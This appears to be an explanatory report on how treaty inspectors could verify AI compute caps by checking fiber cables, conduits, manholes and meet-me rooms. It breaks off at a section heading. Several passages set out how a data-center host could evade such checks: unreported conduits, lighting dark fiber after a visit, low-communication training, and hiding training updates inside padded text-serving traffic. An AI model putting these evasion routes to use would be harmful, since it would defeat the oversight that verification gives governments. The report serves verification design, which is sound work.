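# On-Site Inspection of Fiber Entry Points and Meet-Me Rooms at AI Data Centers

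## Why inspectors would look at the cables entering an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house accelerators, which are chips made for AI computation, such as GPUs (graphics processing units). The largest centers hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. Nearly all the data entering or leaving a site travels as light through glass fibers, in underground cables that come in through the wall. Proposed on-site inspections would let outsiders look at those cables, follow them to the rooms where they end, and compare what they find with what the operator has reported. The case for these inspections rests on a weakness in a popular idea for governing AI, which is to cap the computing power of each site.

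Such a cap could apply to total compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), or to processing speed, counted in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods for international AI agreements, describes both kinds of threshold. Inspectors can check a cap on speed by counting the chips in a building and looking up how fast each one runs. But a training run can span more than one building. Suppose the cap allows 100,000 accelerators of some type per site, and a company runs two sites at the limit, several hundred miles apart. Each site passes inspection. If enough data can flow between them, the company can still train a single model on all 200,000 accelerators, though it loses some computing time waiting for data to cross the link. Counting the chips at either site would not reveal this. A cap on total compute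 has a similar weakness, since a developer could report one big run as several small ones.

The amount of data that must flow between sites depends on the training method. Synchronous training takes a great deal of bandwidth because all sites exchange updates at every step. Far less is needed in low-communication training, where sites work alone for many steps and then exchange compressed or partial updates. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes the worst case, in which training spread over many data centers loses very little efficiency. It concludes that rules on AI development would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. On that assumption, the links between sites matter at least as much as the size of any one site.

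### Fairwater

Microsoft already trains AI models across distant sites, and its Fairwater data centers are the clearest public example. One is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the other is near Atlanta, Georgia, where operations began in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the AI WAN (wide area network), a network of sites that work together on one training job and are connected by dedicated fiber. Microsoft doesn't give the distance between the two sites, saying only that the network reaches "many states away", but they are roughly 650 miles apart in a straight line. Microsoft spread the sites out because land and electricity were easier to get that way, and Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, expects the largest models to need several data centers each.

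According to the same account, the link has to be good because one slow connection leaves the other GPUs idle. Each GPU works through its own slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model at the same time.

Some of the fiber is new, and some Microsoft acquired years ago and repurposed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a more technical account, says the company added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year, which Microsoft says raised its total mileage by more than 25%. A fiber mile normally means one strand running for one mile, so a single cable with 864 strands, a common large size, would account for 120,000 fiber miles over a route of about 139 miles. The figure therefore shows how much fiber Microsoft added, but very little about how many routes it has or where they go. Neither account gives the capacity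 of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, which an inspector would most want to know.

An agreement would also have to say whether a declared site (an AI data center that its owner or government has reported under the agreement and opened to inspection) is one building or the whole campus. Microsoft finished its first data center in Mount Pleasant in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Work on a second has begun and the village board has approved up to 15, as Lehr (2026) reported the same week in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*. Fibers between neighboring buildings cross two walls without leaving the property. If each building gets its own cap, these short cables matter as much as the long ones to Georgia.

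### One fiber from the street to the chip

A fiber-optic cable runs along a road toward the site, passing through a series of underground chambers where crews pull and join cable, which they reach through manholes. From the last chamber, the cable enters the building through a buried pipe called a conduit. Large sites tend to have conduits on more than one side, so that an excavator cutting through one cable doesn't disconnect the whole site.

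The conduit ends in the entrance room, where a technician splices the strand by fusing its end to a strand of indoor cable. Outdoor cable often lacks the fire rating required for a long indoor run, so the splice is usually close to the wall where the cable enters. This arrangement is standard enough that CommScope, a maker of cabling equipment, sells ready-made cabinets for the splice, as its page *Design a Meet-Me Room (MMR) and Fiber Entrance* shows. The entrance room would interest an inspector because every strand in the cable passes through it, including those not yet in use.

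From there the indoor cable runs to the meet-me room, where the fibers of telecommunications carriers connect to those of the site's occupants. The strand ends at a numbered port in a rack of ports called a patch panel, and a short removable cord joins that port to another. A technician can change where the strand leads by moving the cord, which takes about a minute and leaves no mark on the building.

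The other end of the cord, in the usual long-distance case, connects to an optical line terminal. One strand can carry many channels at once, each a separate wavelength of light with its own stream of data. The line terminal combines the channels onto the strand, and another terminal at the far end separates them. Operators generally use strands in pairs, one for each direction, so it is natural to count links by fiber pair. Installed fiber is called "lit" if it carries light and "dark" if it is unused. Dark fiber needs only equipment at its two ends to become a working link.

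A router behind the line terminal passes the data into the site's network, and layers of switches carry it to a server and then to an accelerator. The data normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. An inspector working where the fiber enters the building could therefore measure how much data it carries but not read it.

This description fits two kinds of building. In a colocation center, many companies rent space and many carriers bring in cable. Tenants order cords from their own cages to the meet-me room, and these cords are added and removed all the time. According to CommScope, configuration changes happen in this room first. A single-owner AI campus has one occupant, who may own the fiber outright, and it may have only a plain fiber room instead of a meet-me room. Cables are easier to count there because there are fewer parties and fewer reasons to move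 anything, but the count is harder to check against other evidence. In a colocation center, the carriers, the landlord and the tenants each keep records of the same connection, so inspectors can compare them to look for false entries. On a private campus, the host (the company or state that operates the inspected site) may hold the only records.

### Traffic through the wall and traffic behind it

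Network engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside it "east-west." Most traffic in an AI data center is east-west, because accelerators constantly exchange results during training. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others on the site, in addition to even faster links within its rack.

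Checking traffic of that kind requires attaching something to tens of thousands of internal links, close to the chips and to the host's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues think that even a detailed visual inspection of the hardware at one AI data center might be a substantial task, and that repeating it often for all the world's AI chips would be infeasible. Inspectors would have much less to check at the building's outer wall. A site with 100,000 accelerators may have a handful of cables going out, and whatever it exchanges with another site by fiber has to pass through one of them.

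*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. The device records a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic, so that an auditor can later ask the host to account for it. The scheme counts the company's other sites as part of the outside world, so cables to those sites need the device too. The paper assumes that someone physically monitors the facility to make sure all traffic goes through the device, but it does not cover how to do that monitoring. A host could defeat the scheme with one unreported cable, without breaking its cryptography, so inspectors would have to look for such cables in the manholes and entrance rooms.

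When a training run spans several sites, traffic that would otherwise stay inside one building has to leave it, so inspectors can look for it where the cables enter. Microsoft describes the AI WAN as an extension of the networks inside each Fairwater site. Accelerators in Wisconsin and Georgia use it to exchange the same sort of updates as accelerators in a single hall.

### What the verification proposals ask of inspectors

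Researchers have written much more about what inspectors should do inside a data center than about its cables. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors match chip identifiers to declared inventories, read the chips' activity logs, check total FLOP per second against the limit and look for tampering. They mention that an agreement might limit networking, but their checklist for data center visits includes neither cables nor building entrances. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on six other layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, and treat site inspections and cameras as supplements that a determined state could get around. One of these supplements is the International Atomic Energy Agency's design information verification,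 in which inspectors visit a facility during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues propose it for finding rooms full of undeclared chips, but the same visits could also check for hidden cable conduits. Harack and colleagues come closest to covering cables. Their inspectors would confirm that the building matches its design and that the hardware and its connections are as declared. They also describe a "digital perimeter", a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed, but every version of it assumes that someone has already ruled out other channels of communication. They point to established methods from nuclear arms control for doing this, but do not work through what those methods would involve for fiber-optic cables.

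No agreement now in force appears to grant inspectors this access. The closest recent step in the United States is the accord that President Trump and technology executives announced at the White House on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary and provides for independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A promise to work with outside auditors falls far short of a right to open a manhole. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord is one page long and sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. The six signatories are Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Microsoft, which owns the Fairwater sites, did not sign.

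Verification between governments is at an even earlier stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues write that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The most demanding written proposal is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty whose parties would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared facilities, including measurements of networking. The draft allows for limits on bandwidth between chips to tell permitted uses of AI from prohibited training. It also mentions network bandwidth at a data center's perimeter, along with power draw and heat, as a clue to what goes on inside.

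### An example site and five questions

A hypothetical AI data center has 100,000 accelerators, two entrance rooms and 12 conduits. Four of the conduits hold one 864-fiber cable each, and the other eight are empty. That makes 3,456 fibers, or 1,728 possible pairs. The host declares to inspectors that eight pairs are lit at 1.6 terabits (trillion bits) per second each, for a total of 12.8 terabits per second in each direction.

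If every accelerator had the 800-gigabit connection that Microsoft reports for Fairwater, the connections inside the building would add up to 80,000 terabits per second, about 6,250 times the declared capacity of the site's external connections. Only 16 of the 3,456 fibers are lit, less than half of one percent. The site therefore looks poorly connected for its size on its declaration, but the fiber for a far larger link is already in the ground. An inspector could not tell from the declaration which description matters, so the visit would have to answer five questions.

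1. How many ways into the building are there? The host says 12 conduits. To confirm it, inspectors must show that there is no thirteenth, and Harack and colleagues point out that proving an absence takes far more evidence than proving that a declared object exists.

2. How many fibers come in? The number printed on a cable's jacket gives a starting figure, which inspectors can compare with the splices in the entrance room and the ports on the patch panels.

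3. How much data can the lit fibers carry? The answer depends on the line terminals more than on the glass. With different equipment, the same eight pairs might carry much more than 12.8 terabits per second.

4. Where do they lead? A pair that ends at a public internet exchange and a pair that ends at another training site can look identical in the meet-me room, and the label on the port is the host's own statement.

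5. What has changed since the last visit? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of methods for overseeing AI hardware, rates physical inspection as usable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The example site has 3,440 dark fibers, and the host could connect some of them to new line terminals the week after the inspectors go home.

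## How much fiber matters: from strands to training capacity

The amount of data that a site can exchange with the outside world is the product of three numbers:

capacity = lit fiber pairs × channels per pair × data rate per channel

Inspectors can count the fiber pairs, but the number of channels per pair and the data rate of each channel depend on the line terminals, so inspectors have to determine them by other means. For a rough figure, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an engineering estimate from a group that studies trends in AI, uses 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each, and treats both values as standard for commercial equipment. At those values, one pair carries 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction.

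The example site declares eight lit pairs at 1.6 Tb/s each, which uses two such channels per pair and leaves room for 62 more. If the host filled the eight pairs, they would carry about 410 Tb/s instead of 12.8, and an inspector counting lit fibers would get the same count. If the host also lit and filled the other 1,720 pairs, the site would have about 88,000 Tb/s, or 88 petabits per second (Pb/s), slightly more than the 80 Pb/s of connections inside the building. The fiber could carry this much, though nobody is likely to buy the roughly 110,000 channels it would take.

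The 51.2 Tb/s is a planning figure rather than a physical limit. Four pairs at that rate would match MAREA, a transatlantic cable with a total capacity of 200 Tb/s. Terminals that ran twice as fast would double the capacity of every pair without any new fiber. An agreement that relied on fiber counts would therefore need to state a ceiling per pair, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

Dark fiber is also weak evidence that a site was meant to be linked to another one. Epoch AI puts the cost of burying cable at about $53,000 per kilometer and the cost of the glass at about $57 per pair per kilometer. At those prices, a company that is already digging can add 100 spare pairs for about a tenth more. A sensible builder would leave thousands of dark strands whether or not it planned such a link.

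### Sending updates at every step

In the simplest form of synchronous training, each site has a full copy of the model. The update it sends after every step is a gradient, which lists a proposed change for every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts). Nvidia has already tried this with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. A gradient is as long as the model itself, so:

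bandwidth needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds available for the exchange

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works this out for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a gradient is about 810 gigabytes. The paper estimates that a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each participant has to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second, or about 1 Tb/s each way. The participants in the calculation are pods of 128 chips, but the figure also applies to whole sites, because a site can add up its own chips' gradients and send a single total. Two 800 Gb/s channels would be enough, and each of the example site's lit pairs carries two.

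That assumes a run at Meta's pace. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used up to about 16,000 GPUs, whereas two sites like the example would together have 200,000. If they trained the same model on similar chips, with the same amount of data per step, each step would take about half a second. The link would then have to carry about 12.8 Tb/s, which is the capacity the example site declares. A host could therefore report its capacity truthfully and still have enough to run two sites as one on a model of this size, provided the sites can exchange data in the background throughout each step.

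Sites can also divide the model by layers, so that one site runs the first half and passes its intermediate results to the other. In Llama 3.1 405B, those results are 16,384 values for each token (a word or piece of a word). At Scher and Thiergart's training speed of 2.6 million tokens per second, this comes to about 0.7 Tb/s in each direction, so dividing the model this way would make little difference to how much fiber the sites need.

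Epoch AI's own, much larger design spreads a 10-gigawatt training run, with about 3.7 million GPUs, over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects them. The run trains a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days, with about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Passing the gradients around the ring sends about 1.1 petabits over each link per update. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for this, so that the exchanges lengthen training by 5% at most. Each link then has to carry 6 Pb/s, which takes about 120 filled pairs, or a little over a quarter of one 864-fiber cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

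The figure of 120 pairs depends heavily on that quarter of a second and on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the chips do nothing during the exchange. In practice, the sites could start sending the first parts of the gradient while still computing the rest. If the exchange could run during half of each step, nine pairs per link would be enough. The same training run could therefore use 120 lit pairs or nine, depending on how well the software overlaps the transfers with computation.

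The smallest site in the design would hold about 110,000 GPUs, close to the size of the example site. Suppose the example site replaced that smallest site in the ring and divided its capacity equally between its two neighbors, with no overlap between computing and sending. An inspector would count eight lit pairs whether the site ran at the declared 12.8 Tb/s or filled all eight pairs. At 12.8 Tb/s, each exchange would take almost three minutes, and the 100-day run would take about ten years. With the pairs filled, each exchange would take a little over five seconds, and the run would take about seven months.

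### Sending updates rarely

Low-communication training weakens the link between fiber capacity and training capacity much further. The best-known method is DiLoCo (2023), in which each site sends the total change in its parameters since the last exchange instead of a gradient. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo needs 500 times less bandwidth and loses only a little performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

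A Google team has since built a version for large-scale use, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). The team split the model into 24 fragments. At every step, each group of chips (a "learner", which could be a whole site) sends one fragment to a central program, the syncer, so the whole model is sent once every 24 steps. The syncer calculates how much each learner's fragment has changed since the last shared version, averages the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the updated fragment. The learner keeps training in the meantime and overwrites its copy when the update arrives, normally about two steps later. The syncer can proceed after hearing from just one learner, though it usually allows the others a short grace period. The team mainly wanted to keep training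 going when chips fail, and the low bandwidth comes largely from earlier versions of DiLoCo.

The team also simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need. The table shows the bandwidth, in Gb/s, required to keep the chips computing 95% of the time.

| Sites | Time per step | Updates at every step | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
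| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The last column is for updates compressed to 4 bits per value. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, this compression raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.09%. Compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so there may not be much more to gain from this kind of compression.

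A model with 5 trillion parameters is 1,000 times larger, so if bandwidth grows in proportion, the same table applies with terabits in place of gigabits. With five-second steps, similar to those in the Llama and Epoch AI calculations, two sites would need about 23 Tb/s to exchange updates at every step. Decoupled DiLoCo would reduce this to 390 Gb/s, or to 100 Gb/s in the 4-bit version, which is an eighth of one channel on one fiber pair.

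This scaling assumes that the larger model runs on enough extra chips to keep its steps at five seconds, and that it tolerates 4-bit updates and a 24-step cycle as well as the small one did. Even if only some of its parameters are active for any one token, as in many recent models, the sites still have to exchange all of them. The least certain assumption is probably that quality holds up. In tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that the method roughly matched ordinary training on text and did slightly worse on images. The gap didn't grow between the smallest model and the largest, but a 5-trillion-parameter model would be more than 500 times the size of the largest one tested.

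A host could still use the method to get around a cap even if it lost some efficiency. Epoch AI reports an earlier result in which going from one DiLoCo participant to eight reduced performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute would. Even with that loss, eight linked sites would do the work of more than five. The Google team used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, and it ran about as fast as it did in a single data center. Exchanging updates at every step over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The team called this comparison somewhat contrived because it hadn't tried to reserve extra bandwidth, as anyone planning a large synchronous run would.

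Scher and Thiergart assume much larger savings, with sites exchanging updates 100 times less often and making each one 100 times smaller. That would cut the requirement for Llama 3.1 405B from 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes per second, or about 0.1 Gb/s. The settings Google tested, scaled to the same model, would require about 8 Gb/s, nearly 80 times more. Scher and Thiergart got their number by multiplying results from separate experiments, one of which was on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They acknowledge that it is rough, and it is better read as a guess at how the methods might develop. These methods are still improving, so any bandwidth limit in an agreement would need regular revision. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, replaces the exact exchange among all participants with an approximate one, so that chips spend less time waiting and failed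 connections do less harm.

### Room in the ordinary traffic

Every AI data center has to send out some data because its users are elsewhere. Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates how much a group of 256 GPUs sends out when serving text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that one of its eight-GPU servers generates about 14,800 tokens per second. If 26 of the group's 32 servers generate text and the other six process users' prompts, the group produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token is about 250 bytes when sent with its formatting, so the group sends out about 0.77 Gb/s. The example site has about 390 such groups, so it would send out about 300 Gb/s if it only served text.

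By this estimate, the text traffic could hold three times the 100 Gb/s that two sites would need for a 5-trillion-parameter model. It could also hold the 170 Gb/s that eight sites would need. The host wouldn't have to send more data than usual, because a bare token takes about two of the 250 bytes and most of the rest is repetitive formatting. The host could replace this formatting with training updates and encrypt the result, and the traffic would look the same from outside.

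Two things might still expose the host. Chips can't serve users while they are training, so the site would have fewer customers than its traffic suggested. The balance of traffic might also differ, because a site that serves text sends far more than it receives, whereas sites that exchange updates send and receive similar amounts. The host could disguise this by padding the incoming traffic, and inspectors would notice the pattern only if they were recording traffic.

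Cankaya's estimate covers only text. When working out the cost of monitoring, Cankaya allows for real traffic 100 times higher, which would be 30 Tb/s for the example site, more than twice the 12.8 Tb/s it declares. It is therefore hard to say whether the declared capacity is suspicious. It is about 40 times what text alone would need, but the site also needs capacity for images, video and copies of models, plus a reserve in case a cable fails.

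Scher and Thiergart hope to restrict training by limiting bandwidth, since training updates need far more of it than text does. In their Llama example, a pod needs 131 gigabytes per second to exchange gradients but only 85 kilobytes per second to take in text, a ratio of about 1.5 million. As an illustration, they suggest limiting each pod of 128 chips to 1 megabit per second in each direction. Text would still get through, but they estimate that even low-communication training would run about 100 times slower. Loading the model into a pod's memory would take about 75 days under this limit, so the equipment would have to allow occasional faster transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

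Inspectors could not apply this limit where the cables enter the building, so it has to apply inside, between the pods. For the 780 or so pods at the example site, the limit totals 0.78 Gb/s, about a thousandth of one 800-gigabit channel. That is far below Cankaya's 300 Gb/s, mainly because Scher and Thiergart count bare tokens and Cankaya counts the formatting around them. A cap on the site's total also could not replace a cap on each pod. If the pods can communicate freely with each other, the site can combine their updates and send out a single copy. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, that copy needs only 0.1 Gb/s at the pace of Meta's run.

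### The 25 Gbit/s test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Under its definition, chips form a networked cluster if they share a physical location, if their "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" (the total between separate servers) is more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

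The drafters wanted the bandwidth limit to be higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so that ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. They also wanted it low enough to make it hard to train one model across several small, unmonitored clusters. For the same purpose, they limit the total chip memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes.

The 25 Gbit/s bandwidth test is of little use at a declared AI data center. A single 800-gigabit channel has 32 times the threshold bandwidth. The example site's declared capacity is 512 times the threshold, and its chips are co-located anyway. The test is more useful when an inspector finds a fiber running from a declared site to an undeclared building. If the link carries more than 25 Gbit/s between servers at the two ends, their chips form one cluster, and the second building comes under monitoring even if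 it holds only a dozen H100s.

The wording doesn't specify whether "bandwidth" means the equipment's capacity or its actual traffic. If it means capacity, almost any two large data centers would count as one cluster, because each has far more than 25 Gbit/s to the public internet and could reach the other that way. If it means actual traffic, inspectors would need to measure it, and some forbidden training would fall below the threshold. By the same scaling as before, two sites could train a 1-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit Decoupled DiLoCo over about 20 Gbit/s. The clause about chips "networked to perform workloads together" would still cover this case, but applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing, which an inspector can't determine by examining a cable.

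### What a fiber count can rule out

Counting strands works best at a site with little fiber. If a site had only 12 pairs, they could carry at most about 614 Tb/s, a tenth of one link in Epoch AI's design. Inspectors who trusted the per-pair ceiling could rule out that design at full speed just by counting strands. They wouldn't need to open a line terminal or know where any fiber led, and the host couldn't change the result without laying more cable. At the example site, the same count wouldn't rule out the design, because the 1,728 pairs could carry 14 such links. Inspectors there would have to count the lit pairs, and their result would no longer hold if the host lit more.

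For mid-sized training runs, the number of channels on each fiber pair matters more than the number of fibers. Two sites that exchanged updates for a 5-trillion-parameter model at every step would need about 23 Tb/s. This is more than the example site declares, but it would fit within half the capacity of one fiber pair with every channel in use. To rule out such training at full speed, inspectors would have to confirm that each of the eight lit pairs carries only two channels. Even that would not rule out training a Llama-sized model, because the declared 12.8 Tb/s is enough for one.

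Counting fibers can't rule out low-communication training, because such training needs only part of one channel and every working data center has at least one. Inspectors would also have to know where the fibers lead. If a fiber pair runs directly to another declared site, they can visit both ends, and the agreement can apply a single cap to the two sites together. If the pair runs to an internet exchange, the data can travel on to anywhere, including another training site, so inspectors would need evidence about the traffic itself or about what the chips were doing.

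## Checking conduits, manholes and other ways into the building

A fiber count rules something out only if it includes every cable that leaves the site. The host of the example site declares 12 conduits, so inspectors have to check for a thirteenth and for any way out that isn't a conduit. They can start with the places where builders who follow the usual standards put cables, and ask about anything that looks different.

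### What a normal cable entrance looks like

The main American standard for data center cabling is TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade group. It applies to sites of any size and was last revised in May 2024, according to TIA's *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers* (2024). Several public bodies publish design rules that draw on TIA's standards. The most detailed are probably those in the U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 3-580-01* (2024), which covers telecommunications at military sites. The department has since cancelled that edition, but the dimensions it gives are close to those in civilian guides. These public bodies' rules are for bases, hospitals and universities, so inspectors at a large AI campus should probably expect more conduits and thicker cables.

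Conduits are usually four inches (about 100 millimeters) across. Duke University's *Telecommunication Facility Design Guidelines* (2025) call for at least four of them between a new building and its manhole, which is typically five feet from the wall. The University of Missouri System requires at least three, in reinforced concrete, and a second entrance where possible. For main data facilities, the U.S. Department of Defense calls for separate underground entrances at least 66 feet (20 meters) apart, and cites TIA-942 among its sources. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Infrastructure Standard for Telecommunications Spaces* (2023) sets the same distance between the two entrance rooms of a larger campus. It also puts the entrance point within 50 feet of the bundle of buried conduits, so cables shouldn't run far indoors before they reach a room that inspectors can check.

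Empty conduits are normal too, because laying spare pipe in an open trench is much cheaper than digging a second one. Under the military rules, installers put a removable plug in both ends of each empty conduit and tie a pull string to the back of the plug, ready for the next cable. Duke University seals its conduits indoors to keep out rodents, water and gases. A plug therefore does not suggest that the host is hiding something.

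The number of conduits in use is a poor guide to the number of fibers. An 864-fiber cable like the ones at the example site can be just 11.4 millimeters across (Fiber Broadband Association, *Lightera Introduces 11.4mm Diameter 864 Fiber Cable to Boost Fiber Capacity*, 2025) and would fill only about 1% of a four-inch conduit's cross-section. The densest cable announced in 2018 had 6,912 fibers (Converge Digest, *Fujikura releases 6,912 fiber count optical cable*, 2018), and manufacturers have since doubled that. A single 13,824-fiber cable, less than 40 millimeters across (Wire Journal International, *Lightera high fiber count cable reaches 13,824 fibers for data centers*), would hold four times as many fibers as the example site's four cables combined.

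A conduit can also hold several cables. The U.S. Department of Defense prefers to divide a four-inch conduit with two fabric sleeves of three cells each. With an 864-fiber cable in each of the six cells, one conduit would hold 5,184 fibers, 1.5 times as many as the whole example site has now. Inspectors therefore have to look at every cable in every conduit.

### A visit, step by step

The visit starts with drawings. On military projects, the site drawings show the route and number of new conduits, and a designer certified by BICSI, a professional body for cabling specialists, has to stamp the final set. Inspectors could ask for similar stamped drawings and the name of the person who stamped them. They would also want "as-built" drawings, which record what the contractor actually installed. CU Boulder's *Section D7020 IT Cabling* (2021), the University of Colorado's rules for campus projects,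 requires as-built drawings that include the length of each cable. If the local permit office, the excavation contractor and the carriers have their own records, inspectors can compare them with the host's. A conduit that appears on the contractor's invoice but not on the host's drawing is a very good lead. The comparison can't reveal a conduit that is missing from every record, and the host may resist handing over drawings that would help a saboteur find its cables.

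Next, the inspectors walk along the outside of the outer wall, then the inside, and list every opening and what passes through it. Each opening on one side should match one on the other. Outside, they mostly find pipes, vents and overhead lines, since data cables usually arrive underground. Some conduits come up through the floor slab without crossing a visible wall, so the inspectors also have to look under raised floors and behind cabinets. On the grounds, they look for manhole covers, cable-route markers and strips of fresh pavement that don't match anything on the drawings.

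Then a crew opens the manholes. A large one is a concrete room about 12 feet long, 6 feet wide and 7 feet high. The crew may need to pump water out first, because builders slope conduits to drain away from the building. Conduits leave through openings in the walls, and the military rules require installers to stencil each opening to show where its conduits connect. The inspectors count the conduits that head toward the building and check that the same number reach the entrance room, because a shortfall means that at least one goes somewhere else.

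Equal totals don't prove that the conduits match, so the crew pushes a rod through each empty one until it comes out at the other end. Installers already do this to measure a conduit and find where it ends. At the University of Missouri System, the pull tapes inside the conduits carry sequential numbers, which could provide a second measurement of the length. These checks don't find a conduit that reaches the building without passing through the manhole.

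A loop of spare cable in a manhole is routine, even if it looks odd. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a 75-foot loop in the last manhole before a building, to give technicians slack for repairs. Splice cases, the sealed housings where cables join, deserve more attention because a cable that looks like a single link at the entrance room may divide among several destinations at the first splice case. Under the same rules, when a cable serves several buildings, installers cut only the strands that branch off and leave the others intact.

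The inspectors record whether each conduit is empty and count any cables in it, using a small camera if necessary. They read the jacket of each cable, where manufacturers normally print their name, a date, the number of fibers and a running length mark every foot or meter. If the mark is 1,210 feet in the manhole and 1,290 feet in the entrance room, there are 80 feet of cable between the two points. If the drawings put them 50 feet apart and there is no spare loop, the host needs to account for the other 30 feet. The printed fiber count could be wrong, so the inspectors have to examine the end of the cable to confirm it.

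Finally, they photograph each cable, attach a numbered tag and follow the cable to where it ends. Labels are already routine, and CU Boulder requires them at both ends of a cable and at every splice. The next team could use the inspectors' own tags to confirm that the same cables are still there, but would have to count the cables again to detect any new ones. Following a cable by eye is easy in an entrance room but hard in an overhead tray with hundreds of others, where inspectors can identify most cables by matching the jacket marks at the two ends. If a cable continues through another wall, the inspectors add that opening to their list.

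### Inspecting before the concrete goes in

In design information verification, nuclear inspectors check for hidden rooms and piping, starting from floor plans that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency's inspectors rely on visual observation, simple tools for measuring length and satellite images. They sometimes bring equipment that can detect changes to a room or find underground rooms nearby. They visit during and after construction to make sure the design doesn't make violations easy to hide and to get accurate information for planning later inspections.

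The method suits conduits because inspectors can see every pipe in an open trench, and it would fit easily into an AI data center's construction schedule. At military sites, a government representative must inspect the pipes before the contractor pours concrete around them and again before anyone fills the trench. The representative also watches the contractor pull a test plug through each new conduit. An AI agreement could have a treaty inspector attend these checks too, without delaying the work any further.

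The Department of Veterans Affairs tells builders to finish entrance rooms before other telecommunications spaces, so that carriers can bring in their circuits while the rest of the building is under construction. An inspector who arrived with the first chips would therefore be months too late to see the trenches. The host would have to declare a site during construction, before it held any accelerators, and the agreement would need a rule about which building sites count. Planned electrical capacity might serve as the test.

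At a finished site, the inspectors have only indirect evidence of what is underground. Ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes, can pick up plastic pipe as well as metal, although wet clay limits how deep it works. The U.S. Department of Defense requires the use of this radar as far as possible where buried utilities are more than 35 years old, because the records may be incomplete. The department also warns that the exact position of a pipe is certain only once someone has seen it. A test hole through a road doesn't need to be more than a foot square at the surface, so inspectors can dig to check a few suspicious echoes, but digging up the whole perimeter isn't practical. Locating equipment that traces metal is less helpful because it can't detect glass or plastic. Contractors add a wire to new conduits so that this equipment can find them,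 but someone hiding a conduit would presumably leave the wire out.

Old satellite images may be the best substitute for having watched the construction, since a large campus takes years to build and commercial satellites may have photographed it many times. The images could show an open trench if a satellite passed over before the contractor filled it. However, contractors can also bore a hole underground and pull the conduit through it, which disturbs the surface mainly at the two ends. They routinely do this to get under roads, and they could do it to add a conduit years after the inspectors approved the trenches.

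An agreement would probably have to cover old and new buildings on the same campus. At Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, for example, inspectors could still watch crews dig the later trenches, but not those for the first building, which is complete. To reach similar confidence about the finished building, they could reasonably ask for more evidence, such as test holes and contractors' records. If the host refuses, the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation, as Baker and colleagues note. They also note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate.

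### Thin cables, shared openings and neighboring buildings

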